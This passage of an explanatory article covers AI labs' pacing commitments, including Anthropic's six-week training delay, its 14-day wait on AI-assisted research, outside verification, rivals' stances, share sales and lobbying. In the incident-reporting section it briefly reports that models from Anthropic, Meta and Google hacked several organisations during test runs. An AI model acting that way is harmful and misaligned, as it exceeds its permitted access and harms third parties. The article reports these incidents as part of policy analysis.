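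Amodei is counting on the second of these. He has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a responsible company attracts talented people and its rivals have to match its standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's adoption of embedded evaluators fits this theory. thezvi objects that Anthropic also has to stay near the front for rivals to follow its example, which encourages everyone else to go faster.

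After Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a year's worth of progress takes six months, so a six-week delay offsets less than a quarter of the time saved.

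#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also experimenting with a limit on automated AI research. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model to help make future ones more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

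A 14-day wait would be a modest inconvenience, but a 60-day wait would slow research considerably, at least if it applied to every new model. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every seven weeks, roughly the gap between Anthropic's two big releases that autumn. With a 14-day wait, its researchers would have to use the previous model for two weeks out of every seven. With a 60-day wait, the next model would be ready before they could use the one just finished, so their research would always run at least one generation behind. Amodei's proposal, however, may cover only much more capable models.

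#### Can anyone check?

A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, asks how anybody outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Only the company knew the original date, and only it will know when training starts. It also decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule, and it alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

The one piece of outside evidence is a prospectus filed on 26 October, in which Anthropic had already told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". As Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement there could have legal consequences, so the delay is probably real. But Anthropic presented the same decision first as a risk to investors and then, after selling them shares, as an example for the industry. Embedded evaluators could settle the remaining doubts if Anthropic let them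 confirm the dates.

Critics who want a slowdown thought Anthropic had done too little. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. The United States would resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei answers that a pause would let authoritarian states build AI first and would delay great benefits, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. thezvi would like him to explain how Anthropic would find out if companies couldn't build AI safely.

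### Google, Meta and xAI

Google does not appear to have announced any comparable delay. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them leads an index of coding agents. In September Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". In the essay that Hassabis had supported, Amodei gave recursive self-improvement as his first reason for slowing down.

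Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, not Google, which may explain part of the gap. He has also said since January that slowing down requires coordination, so waiting for an agreement is consistent with his position. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is waiting for its rivals or never intends to slow down.

Google was also slower to disclose its incident. Anthropic announced on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a similar case on 5 August. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but Google revealed this only on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. This suggests that voluntary incident reporting, which nearly all the experts in the 2023 GovAI survey supported, can depend on outside inquiries.

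Musk gave pacing a brief endorsement, but his company had raised $20 billion to accelerate its AI development, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes. Mark Zuckerberg signed the Accord and called it a significant step, but he praised its controls and audits, and supporting those doesn't imply support for pacing.

### Share sales

Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. In its prospectus, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described how it could come to be worth more than $2 trillion. According to Karpf, it also told investors it could compete for $30 trillion in potential revenue.

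Anthropic also kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first pacing essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the share sale. None of this contradicts what Amodei said, since he never proposed to stop releasing models. But it means Anthropic will bear the costs of his policy on a future model, while it earns money from its current ones on schedule.

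Amodei points to times when Anthropic gave up revenue. He wrote in October that holding back an earlier version of Mythos from February to June had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. If so, that was a bigger sacrifice than the six-week delay, and Anthropic made it before it had a share price to protect.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. MSCI, an index provider, added the company to its global indexes that same day, which forced many funds to buy the shares. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors regard the delay as good marketing. At most, it shows that the news did not scare them off.

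Altman said in September that OpenAI would postpone its own public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". This reason makes sense, because public shareholders might sell their shares if the company paused for long. But OpenAI was reportedly also trying to raise at least $30 billion privately, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and private investors expect a return too.

### Lobbying and campaign money

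Alex Bores, a New York legislator and a sponsor of the pacing framework, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. His example, which Axios reports, is that OpenAI tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Within weeks of that accusation, OpenAI had accepted voluntary outside audits in the White House Accord.

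The two positions are compatible if OpenAI objects to state laws and not to audits. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 on those grounds and asked for federal rules instead. OpenAI's Dean Ball told Axios that the lack of a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents was "the big issue", and OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require. But federal rules did not come, and a company that blocks state laws while waiting for them operates without either set of rules.

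Amodei takes the opposite position on state laws. He says he publicly fought a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, and he wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. That is hard to explain as an attempt to favour Anthropic, because liability could cost the company a lot of money. His support for tighter limits on chip sales to China is easier to explain as favouring Anthropic, because those limits also hold back its competitors.

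Campaign spending was similarly divided. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It favours a single national policy over state rules, and its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. That gives Bores a reason to think badly of OpenAI, though Brockman gave as an individual and the company did not contribute. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees to support industry-friendly state candidates. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.
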